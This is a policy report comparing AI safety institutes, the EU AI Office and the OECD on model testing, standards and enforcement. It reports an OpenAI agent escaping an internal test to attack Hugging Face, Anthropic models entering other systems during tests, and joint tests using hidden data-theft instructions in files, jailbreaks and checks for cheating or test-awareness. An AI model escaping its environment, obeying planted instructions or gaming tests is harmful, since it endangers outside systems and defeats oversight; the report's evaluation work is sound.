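# How AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office and the OECD divide AI safety work

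## What each body is for and what it may do

National AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) all work on the risks of advanced AI. The institutes are government offices, most founded since 2023, that test the most capable AI models and study how to test them better. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models (models that can write, program and answer questions across many fields) under the EU's AI Act. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation through which governments gather evidence and agree on definitions and non-binding standards. All of them deal with the same few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

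These bodies differ most in what they may require of AI companies. A company may decline if the safety institute in London, Washington or Tokyo asks for access to a model or for an account of how the company keeps it safe. Since 2 August 2026, a company that refuses such a request from the EU AI Office can be fined. The OECD does not request access to models and cannot impose penalties, so it sends companies a questionnaire.

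### The national safety institutes

The first AI safety institutes date from November 2023, when the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the UK and the US each announced one. The UK formed its institute from the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government had set up in April 2023 to work on the most advanced models. Japan followed with its own institute in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together as technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They mainly carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. A typical evaluation tests whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon.

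Without regulatory powers, an institute sees a model before release only if the company agrees. One reason to agree is that some tests touch on national security and can be run only by government staff with clearance, as *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's website, points out. Another is the institute's reputation. *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that some AI companies told the Centre for Future Generations they had picked the British institute because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the incentives, since an institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate has to give them a reason to.

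Safety institutes depend on companies for access to models, and an institute that embarrasses a company has no legal claim to see its next one. Critics worry about regulatory capture, where an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Iyer (2024) notes in *From Safety to Innovation* that this concern is awkward for institutes that need good relations with companies to get any access.

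The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is the best funded. It sits in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. An opinion article in Mint, *AI oversight*, puts its 2025 settlement at £240 million and its annual budget at about £66 million. The Chancellor added £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The institute has no regulatory powers, but it has standing inside government. According to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it feeds into regulatory regimes and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

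Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By mid-October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name matches an executive order of 29 September that requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. In a 2026 statement, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The centre's influence over companies is largely limited to what it called "voluntary product improvements" in that statement.

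CAISI has very little money for this work. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Mint's figure of £66 million for the British budget is closer to the second ratio at recent exchange rates.

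Money may be a smaller problem for the centre than turnover in its leadership and limits on what it can publish. The White House removed a new director within days in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent head and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Some observers expect closer ties to the White House to bring the centre prominence and perhaps funding, while others expect politics to shape its findings. The more immediate loss for bodies abroad is the published assessments, because their testers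 cannot build on unpublished results.

The US centre that tests AI models has no hard power over AI companies, though other parts of the government do. In 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The centre is part of that department but was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer.

The institutes of Japan, Singapore and France are less publicly visible, and the best comparative accounts of them date from 2024. Japan's is attached to the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and works mainly on evaluation design and possible standards. Neither Araujo and colleagues nor the Centre for Future Generations could give a figure for its budget. Singapore gave the role to its existing Digital Trust Centre, a research centre with a S$50 million grant from 2022, whose remit also covers safe model design and ways of showing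 where AI-generated content comes from. France started with an evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. In early 2025 the government brought both into INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, together with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and a state unit that analyses digital platforms. INESIA is a federation under government coordination and has no legal personality of its own, so a foreign body that wants to cooperate with it has to deal with several organisations, each with its own older mandate.

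### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is often listed among the safety institutes and does some of the same work, but its legal status is different. A Commission decision of January 2024 set it up within the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) and made it subject to that department's annual management plan (European Commission, 2024). The Office is therefore not an independent agency. The Commission holds the powers and exercises them through the Office, whose head answers to the same political leadership as the rest of the Commission.

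The EU AI Office's mandate comes from the AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops one and places it on the EU market, must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of a "model with systemic risk" must also evaluate it, reduce the risks they find, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Office supervises compliance with these duties. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it also supervises AI systems that a provider builds on its own model and AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities in the member states handle the other systems.

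These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission could not investigate breaches, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also cut a model off from the EU market, as McNeil (2026) mentions in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*.

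The Office quickly used the lightest of these powers, the formal request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. One set dealt with safety, security and outside evaluation of models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data.

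It is unclear whether the Office has enough staff for heavier work. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists more than 125 staff across six units, most of which do work unrelated to testing models, such as robotics and research excellence or health. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later gave a total of more than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, in a parliamentary reply that Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 in the evaluation unit, and McNeil reported that 38 more people were joining the Office as enforcement began. Some of these figures may describe the same team. By any of them, the supervisory staff is well short of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends by 2030,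 a figure Lawfare cites in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

An older dispute is whether one office should both research AI safety and enforce the law. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations argued that the two roles are hard to combine. Companies may tell a regulator less than they would tell a laboratory, and the AI Office had been slow to hire a head of AI safety, while the British institute was recruiting well-known researchers within weeks. The Centre suggested that the AI Office concentrate on enforcement and leave research to a new European institution. The complaint about hiring is weaker now that the safety unit has over 40 people, but the concern about candour remains. Combining the roles also has a large advantage. When the AI Office finds a danger, it can order the provider to deal with it, whereas a British tester can only tell the company and the rest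 of government.

### The OECD

The OECD was established in 1961 and had 38 member countries in mid-2024, mostly wealthy democracies, including the US, the UK, Japan and most EU states. The European Commission takes part in its work but is not a member. The OECD can adopt binding decisions, but on AI it has relied on recommendations, which commit governments politically and do not bind companies. The best known are the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which governments revised in 2024.

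The OECD works by consensus. A text passes when no member objects, so a single government can block or weaken it. This makes agreement slow and tends to make the wording broad. But governments that regulate AI very differently have already accepted any definition the OECD agrees on, which is why legislators borrow from it. The AI Act takes its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD's.

In July 2024 the OECD merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that Canada, France and other governments had launched in 2020 to connect policy with expert research. The combined body kept the partnership's name and started with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members and six others, including India, Brazil and Singapore. Countries outside the OECD now take part in the OECD's AI work as equals of its members, which extends the reach of its definitions beyond its own membership.

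The OECD cannot investigate companies. It has no right to enter premises, demand documents or inspect models, and a company that answers its questionnaire badly, or not at all, risks only its reputation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US opposition to international regulation. The US can block texts at the OECD, so its opposition will probably keep the OECD's AI work voluntary for now.

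### The Network that joins them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect their institutes. The resulting group formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not members, and Kenya joined without having signed.

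In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the international network of AI safety institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. According to the British release, the change reflects the group's evolving priorities. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own names. It also describes more exactly what the members can do together, which is to work out how to measure advanced AI.

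The Network has no power over any company. The AI Office represents the EU in it, so a body that can fine AI companies exchanges methods with bodies that depend on those companies' goodwill. France is represented twice, through its own institute and through the EU.

### Who does what, and where the work collides

The table shows whether a company must cooperate with each body on each task. "Legal duty" means that the law requires the company to cooperate. "Voluntary" means that the body does the work but the company may decline to take part. "None" means that the body does not do that work. The Network has no column because it acts only through its members.

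| Task | National safety institutes | EU AI Office | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devising test methods | voluntary | voluntary | none |
| Testing models | voluntary | legal duty | none |
| Handling incidents | voluntary | legal duty | voluntary |
| Collecting company reports | none | legal duty | voluntary |
| Writing standards | voluntary | voluntary | voluntary |
| Enforcing the law on companies | none | legal duty | none |

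The AI Office's entry under methods and standards is "voluntary" because providers of models with systemic risk must test them but can choose how to show that they have done so properly. They can follow the EU's Code of Practice, which the Office drew up with developers and outside experts, or use some other adequate means. The institutes' entry under incidents is the weakest in the table. The governments that met in Seoul wanted their network to monitor AI incidents worldwide, but companies don't have to report incidents to any institute. Providers must report them to the EU immediately, as cash.ch notes in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The OECD compiles its incident data largely from news coverage.

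If two or more entries in a row are not "none", the bodies can interfere with each other's work. If the entries are weak, some of the work can go undone.

Duplication means that two bodies do the same work without benefit. For example, a company might explain its risk management to the AI Office, as the law requires, and then explain it again in the OECD's questionnaire. If readers learn nothing new from the second account, the few weeks spent on it were wasted.

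Conflict means that two bodies make incompatible demands. The American export controls on Mythos and Fable show how this could happen. If the AI Office demanded access to a model that a US order barred the company from making available abroad, the company might have to break either EU or US law, depending on the terms of the order. This case is hypothetical, but the AI Office's power to demand access and US export controls on models both now exist.

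One possible gap in these bodies' work is investigating incidents that happen while companies test their models. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which its own models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt whether the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official says it can apply if a model escapes its test environment and the effects reach the EU market. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but if the specialists are right, none of the bodies in the table can compel the companies to explain. The British government seems to have seen a similar gap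 at home, since its 2026 Budget put £40 million into a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents.

Two bodies can have good reason to test the same model, because a repeated test is sometimes replication, the ordinary scientific practice of checking a result by getting it again. Test results depend on the wording of the prompts, the tools the model can use and the testers' skill at bringing out dangerous abilities. How much a second test helps depends on how independent it is of the first. To use invented numbers, suppose a model has a serious flaw and any competent team has a 60 percent chance of finding it. One team will miss it 40 percent of the time, while two teams working independently will both miss it only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But if the second team runs the same prompts with the same tools, it will mostly miss what the first team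 missed, and the chance that both miss the flaw stays near 40 percent.

In 2026, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre, according to Transformer, although the centre appears to have tested at least one of the Anthropic models. This may mean that testing by a second institute was worthwhile. But the American testers may also have found vulnerabilities that nobody published, and while their reports stay closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the two teams usefully checked each other's findings or merely repeated the same work. Araujo and colleagues, writing about overlap between the institutes and older organisations, concluded that redundancy is not necessarily bad. For model testing, that holds only if the teams use different methods and can see each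 other's results.

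## Agreeing test methods and turning them into standards

A test method begins in one laboratory as a set of tasks, instructions and a rule for scoring the answers. It must pass through several other bodies before a company can rely on it in law. The institutes in the Network try it out together and record what they agree on. Standards organisations can turn the agreed practice into a formal standard. The European Commission can then publish a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, after which a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

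Methods for testing general-purpose models are about halfway to becoming standards. The Network ran three joint tests in 2024 and 2025 and published its first guidance in July 2026, but under EU law providers still rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard for these models exists. One method at this stage is automated grading, in which one language model scores another's answers. Nobody can read a hundred thousand answers by hand, so the institutes need automated grading, but their own exercises show how often it goes wrong.

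### The three joint tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, used the published reports of all three exercises to record what each of the Network's ten members did. The last row of the table is based on their record.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
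| Other participants | Input from members the report does not name | The other seven members | The other members except the US |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | One closed and one open model for fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | Three public benchmarks | 699 prompts on five kinds of harm, plus two hacking benchmarks | 158 tasks on fraud and data leaks, plus hacking tests |
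| Languages | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| AI Office | No recorded role | Discussion and analysis | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records |

The first exercise was a trial run before the Network's opening meeting in San Francisco. The three institutes tested Llama, a model anyone can download, on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. They wanted to find out whether they would all get the same results from the same test. They knew that two of the benchmarks were too easy to teach them anything new about the model.

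The US, British and Singaporean institutes got different scores when they tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three showed the model eight solved examples and had it reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the US institute measured 96.4 percent correct, the British 94.8 and the Singaporean 89.9. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the differences to how their programs picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text they allowed for its reasoning. Correcting the testing software raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, to 96.2 percent.

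On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions. They reported F1 scores, which combine how many of the model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step and got 82.7. The British score shows how the model performs with little help, while the American one is closer to what it can do with careful prompting. A reader who didn't know the methods could easily mistake the difference for an error by one of the teams.

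*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards, the measures that make it refuse harmful requests, hold up in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore ran them all through two models, and a third model graded the answers. People at the institutes who knew the languages then graded the answers again. In the human grading, an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's, and every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 percent of English. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's rules.

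Comparing the automated and human graders was more useful for later work. The automated grader disagreed with the humans on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9 percent in Japanese. In most of these disagreements, the model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair, and the model explained what the test would need and added cautions. The automated grader accepted the answer because it contained a warning, but the human rejected it because the detail amounted to help.

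Human graders also had difficulty, because the right answer to some prompts depends on the country's law. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, and one prompt meant to test respect for copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Good translation does not solve this problem, so anyone who wants to turn the test into an international standard will have to rewrite such prompts for each legal system or drop them.

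The British institute led a separate set of hacking tests in the same exercise. It ran 40 tasks ten times each in both English and Korean (800 runs) and 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each (130,000 runs), according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). This time the members agreed on the prompts and software before they started, and they spent less time afterwards working out how to interpret each other's results.

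The third exercise dealt with agents, models that act through tools such as email, files or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In the first, the user openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The third kind concerned only data leaks, and the request was harmless but carelessly worded. For example, several contacts might have the same name, so the agent could easily send private information to the wrong one. All the tools were simulated, so no money or data could leave the laboratory.

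The scoring rule mattered as much as the tasks. An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it outright, so partial completion counted as a failure. Refusing a harmless task outright also counted as a failure. A laboratory that counted every refusal as a pass would report a much higher pass rate for an overcautious agent from the same transcripts.

The institutes used two automated graders in this exercise, partly because a single grader had proved unreliable in the previous one. Adan and colleagues report that the graders disagreed with humans on between 15 and 41 percent of tasks, depending on the grader, and most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Agents are probably harder to grade than chatbots because the grader has to follow a series of actions. If a grader disagrees with humans on 20 percent of tasks, its pass rate could be 20 points too high, 20 points too low or, if the errors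 cancel out, exactly right, and nobody can tell which without a human check.

The AI Office played a small but growing part in these exercises. It contributed to discussions in the second, and in the third it ran hacking tests itself and four of its people co-wrote the report. The published reports don't show it leading an exercise or designing new tasks, though they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Taking part this way lets a regulator learn how to test with few resources. But the British and Singaporean institutes have therefore made most of the decisions about what counts as harm in the tests and how to score it, and the AI Office may one day apply those decisions to companies.

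Kenya was in the opposite position. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud for the third exercise, but the leaders ran and scored them. Adan and colleagues argue that such a member contributes to the evaluation without gaining the ability to carry one out. Canada, a rich country, did not run models in any exercise either, so money is not the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to specialise. It matters more for the quality of the results that the automated graders did badly in Kiswahili and that the people best able to notice had no control over the scoring.

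### What the members have agreed

In December 2025 the American centre hosted the other members and industry representatives in San Diego. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, sets out the points of agreement in about a page. The members agreed that evaluators should say what a test is for before they run it, and publish enough about their methods for others to repeat it. Evaluators should also decide whether to measure the model's best or ordinary performance, and set up the test to match. The members also want them to check transcripts for errors, describe each test separately, state how uncertain the result is and cover more than one language and culture. Non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings.

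Few scientists would object to anything on the list, but it gives the AI Office and the voluntary institutes a common starting point for judging a test report. The members had seen for themselves in November 2024 the problems that arise without it.

Members and industry had not settled whether every test should start from an account of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm, or which measurements to put first when money and staff are short. They disagreed about how flexible a template for test reports should be. They did not know how best to test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, as opposed to the model alone. They also had not agreed how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model.

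By July 2026 three members had addressed some of these questions in their own papers, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore wrote about testing whole systems. Canada argued for being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding dangerous details, such as test data on chemical or biological weapons. France advised testers with few resources to ask first what decision the result will inform, and then run a light test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile. Report templates remain an open question, which makes reports harder to compare.

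The same month, at a meeting in Seoul, the Network presented its first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments, and it takes them through a test in order:

1. State the purpose of the test, define precisely what ability it should measure and say what it leaves out.
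2. Survey the existing benchmarks. Check that a candidate measures the right ability, that it is neither too easy nor too hard, and that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
3. Write a protocol that covers the tasks, the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring.
4. Split the tasks into three separate groups: two to five for a first look by hand, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the set-up, and 20 to 30 percent for the result to be reported.
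5. Adjust prompts and settings until they bring out the ability, and record every version, including the ones that did not work.
6. Check any automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample of answers.
7. Give each version of the code a number, begin with small runs and keep full logs of both the tested model and the grader.
8. Read transcripts for bugs, unexpected refusals and cheating, such as looking up the answers online, and for signs that the model has recognised the test as a test. Report the result with its margin of error.

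The fourth step guards against the common mistake of adjusting the prompts and reporting the score on the same tasks, which inflates the score because the prompts have come to suit those tasks. The step also leaves a smaller sample for the final result. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, perhaps 25 would remain, and if the model passed 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks matters more.

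The guidance is the first common text of the Network, which includes the AI Office, and it draws heavily on one country's testing practice. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American centre's parent body, had already published.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do, using existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, as well as studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. These omitted tests matter most for the AI Act's serious risks, and two of the Network's exercises dealt with safeguards or agents. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, and they plan to cover agents next.

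### Making two results comparable

A hypothetical example shows why these settings matter to the bodies that will use the results. Suppose a national institute and the AI Office test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 30, and solves each of the remaining 30 in three attempts out of ten.

The institute gives the model one attempt at each task. It should see about 49 successes, made up of the 40 tasks the model always solves and 9 of the 30 it has a 30 percent chance of solving. But the institute's tight limit on answer length cuts off one correct answer in ten, so it reports a pass rate of 44 percent. The AI Office sets a generous limit, allows five attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This raises the chance of solving each of the 30 uncertain tasks to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. The Office should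 therefore see about 25 of them solved, and with the 40 certain ones it reports a pass rate of 65 percent.

The two tests gave results 21 points apart for the same model. If the company had promised stronger safeguards for any model that passes at least half of these tasks, it would have to add them under the AI Office's result but not under the institute's.

Raising the limit on answer length brings the institute's figure to 49 percent. If both bodies then agree to report the average success rate of a single attempt, the AI Office's figure also falls to 49 percent. If they had agreed to count only tasks that the model solves in at least three of five attempts, both would have reported about 45 percent. Each rule is defensible, but they measure different things. An attacker who can try five times needs to succeed only once, while a business that uses the model for routine work cares how often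 the model's first attempt succeeds.

Even with identical settings, the two results would differ slightly by chance. If each body made one attempt per task, their pass rates would typically differ by about 3 percentage points, and by 7 or more roughly one time in twenty. Averaging five attempts at every task would cut this variation by more than half.

Before comparing two pass rates, then, the bodies have to match the following settings or at least know how they differed.

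| Setting | What to match | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version, the service running it, safeguards on or off | Different services can run the same model with different abilities |
| Tasks | The exact items and their language | Tasks used for adjusting the set-up give flattering scores |
| Instructions | Wording and number of solved examples | SQuAD2.0 scores ran from 73.3 to 82.7 |
| Generation | Randomness, reasoning effort, length of answer | More reasoning usually raises the score |
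| Tools | Tools available and number of steps allowed | An agent that runs out of steps fails tasks it could solve |
| Attempts | Number per task and how to combine them | 49 or 65 percent in the example |
| Scoring | How software reads the answer, the grader, its criteria and the human check | Graders disagreed with humans on 15 to 41 percent of agent tasks |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science holds that scoring should always be the same, since otherwise a comparison partly reflects differences between graders. Instructions can vary, because the best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another, and a tester looking for the most a model can do should use whatever works. If two bodies are looking for a dangerous ability and one gets a higher score, the higher score is usually more informative, provided that the model did not cheat and the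 scoring was sound. The other body should then repeat the test with the more successful instructions, and the two scores should not be averaged, because that would hide what the better test found.

### From guidance to a standard

The Network's guidance is voluntary. Formal standards are mostly voluntary too, but they can become binding when a law refers to them (Fort, 2024, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*).

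The main international route to a standard is through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), private organisations that bring together national standards bodies. In August 2024, their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, had 39 participating members, with 31 AI standards published and 35 in preparation. A member proposes a standard and the others vote on whether to take it up. If they agree, a working group of experts writes a draft. The national bodies then comment and vote on the draft, with one vote each.

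Safety institutes are not members of ISO. Each country sends one organisation, usually its national standards body, so an institute with a good test method has to advise that body or get one of its own experts into the working group. This may be worth the effort, because an institute could contribute knowledge of AI and speak for the public. Fort points out that most members of SC 42 are general standards organisations without deep knowledge of AI. They collect the views of interested parties at home, which gives companies a chance to dominate.

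The process is also slow. Members typically revise a standard every five years, although they can start sooner. A standard that named particular hacking tasks would be out of date long before then. General rules about testing, such as requiring testers to record their settings and check their graders, are probably a better subject for ISO because they would last much longer. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, which is a nuisance for small testing organisations.

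In Europe the corresponding bodies are CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical technology. They work closely with ISO and IEC and can adopt an international standard as a European one. A *harmonised* standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission assesses it and publishes its reference in the Official Journal.

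Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a provider whose model conforms to a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the Act's duties, as far as the standard covers them. The Commission can still challenge the provider, for example by showing that it did not follow the standard. A provider may use another method instead, but must then satisfy the Commission that the method is adequate. Lawyers therefore tend to advise companies to follow harmonised standards, and a voluntary standard can be close to mandatory in practice.

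Work on such standards for general-purpose models is at an early stage. The Commission made its main request to CEN and CENELEC in 2023, before the EU had agreed its rules for these models, and the request concerned high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select staff. If standards for general-purpose models are late or inadequate, the Commission can write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, under conditions set out in the Act.

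The Code of Practice already contains some rules on test methods. As the Network's guidance notes, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity (the result comes from the model's ability and not from a bug), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team can get the same result). Singapore's first score on GSM8K would have failed the internal validity requirement.

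The Network's guidance may also have legal weight without becoming a standard. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but does not specify which ones. The AI Office could reasonably treat guidance from ten governments' testing bodies as evidence of the state of the art, and could ask a company that departed from it to explain why. But a company cannot be sure of this in advance, as it could with a harmonised standard.

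A standard for automated grading would still need to specify how many answers humans must check and how much disagreement between human and automated grades is acceptable. The Network's guidance calls for a "representative sample" and sets no limit on disagreement. Error rates vary so much between languages that a single limit would either be too loose for English or rule out automated grading in Telugu.

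The AI Office can take a test method further towards a legal rule than any other member of the Network, because it takes part in the Network's tests, drew up the Code and oversees the European work on standards for the AI Act. The American centre can recommend a method and help companies adopt it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the centre's task as helping industry to develop voluntary standards, and adds that it will use the Network to advocate for US interests. The same method could be a recommendation in the US and part of a legal duty in the EU. Companies would still be better off than with two different methods, because one well-documented test could serve both purposes. However, the American side may be more cautious about what it agrees to in the Network if American companies might later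 have to follow it in Europe.

In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, Tiedrich (2026) also expects governments to differ on whether to make evaluations compulsory, even once the methods are mature. Tiedrich argues that they still share an interest in better tests, because current ones often fail to predict how AI performs in real use.

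### Where the OECD's catalogue fits

The OECD helps people find methods that others have developed. Its Catalogue of Tools and Metrics is an online directory for people who want to build and use trustworthy AI. An institute can use it to make a published tool known beyond the Network's ten members, and an evaluator can consult it when surveying the available tests, the second step in the Network's guidance.

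A listing in the OECD's catalogue has no legal effect and is a much weaker signal than a standard. National bodies have not voted on the entry, and the Commission does not presume that a company using it complies with EU law. The catalogue is therefore a starting point for testers. Its link with the Network is also weak. The Network's guidance refers evaluators to Inspect and Moonshot, the British and Singaporean testing software, which come with many public benchmarks, and does not mention the catalogue.

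The two could easily support each other. If the catalogue recorded which institutes had repeated a test, with what settings and in which languages, an evaluator in a country without an institute could quickly see whether the method was reliable. The OECD would only need to collect what the institutes already publish, without testing any models itself.

### Who should write the standards

Fort's 2024 paper proposes three ways for institutes to help write standards. They differ mainly in which countries take part. Fort judges them by how quickly they could react to new technology, how widely others would accept the results and how much expertise they could draw on. She does not ask governments to pick one, because different standards suit different groups.

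In the first model, the signatories from the 2024 Seoul summit would write standards through their institutes. A small group of like-minded governments with strong technical staff could work quickly and revise its standards often. Fort considers this approach suitable for test methods and for safety thresholds, the levels of ability at which an AI model becomes too dangerous to release without further protection. The group could later submit its work to SC 42. The weakness is that China and others might reject standards from a group of mostly rich countries, and the established standards organisations might resent the competition. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

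In the second, the US and China would negotiate, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories. The two countries lead in AI, so an agreement between them would influence other countries. Fort is thinking more of procedures that build trust, such as incident response plans, than of detailed tests. She recognises the political obstacles, including American suspicion of China's conduct in international organisations.

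The third model uses the existing process in SC 42, with institutes as advisers. SC 42 already has broad membership, including Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. This model needs the least political effort to start, but it is the slowest of the three. Fort recommends it for shared vocabulary and for technical rules that let systems work together, where wide participation matters more than speed.

Developments since then have come closest to the first model, in a weaker form. The Network began work in November 2024 and produced its first guidance 20 months later, which is quick compared with ISO. But its members have written advice for evaluators, not the common safety thresholds that Fort hoped for. Thresholds are much harder to agree on than test methods, because they require governments to decide how much risk is acceptable. The US has meanwhile moved away from the second model, at least within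 the Network. NIST lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of US participation, which leaves little room for China in the Network. Any institute can still take the third route if it can persuade its national standards body to propose a method.

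## Getting access to a model and testing it

Agreed test methods are of little use without access to the model. If a company has not released a model, or has released it only to selected customers, a tester needs the company's agreement or a law requiring it to provide access. The national safety institutes depend on companies' agreement. The EU AI Office can also use the AI Act to require access, but so far it has mostly relied on agreement.

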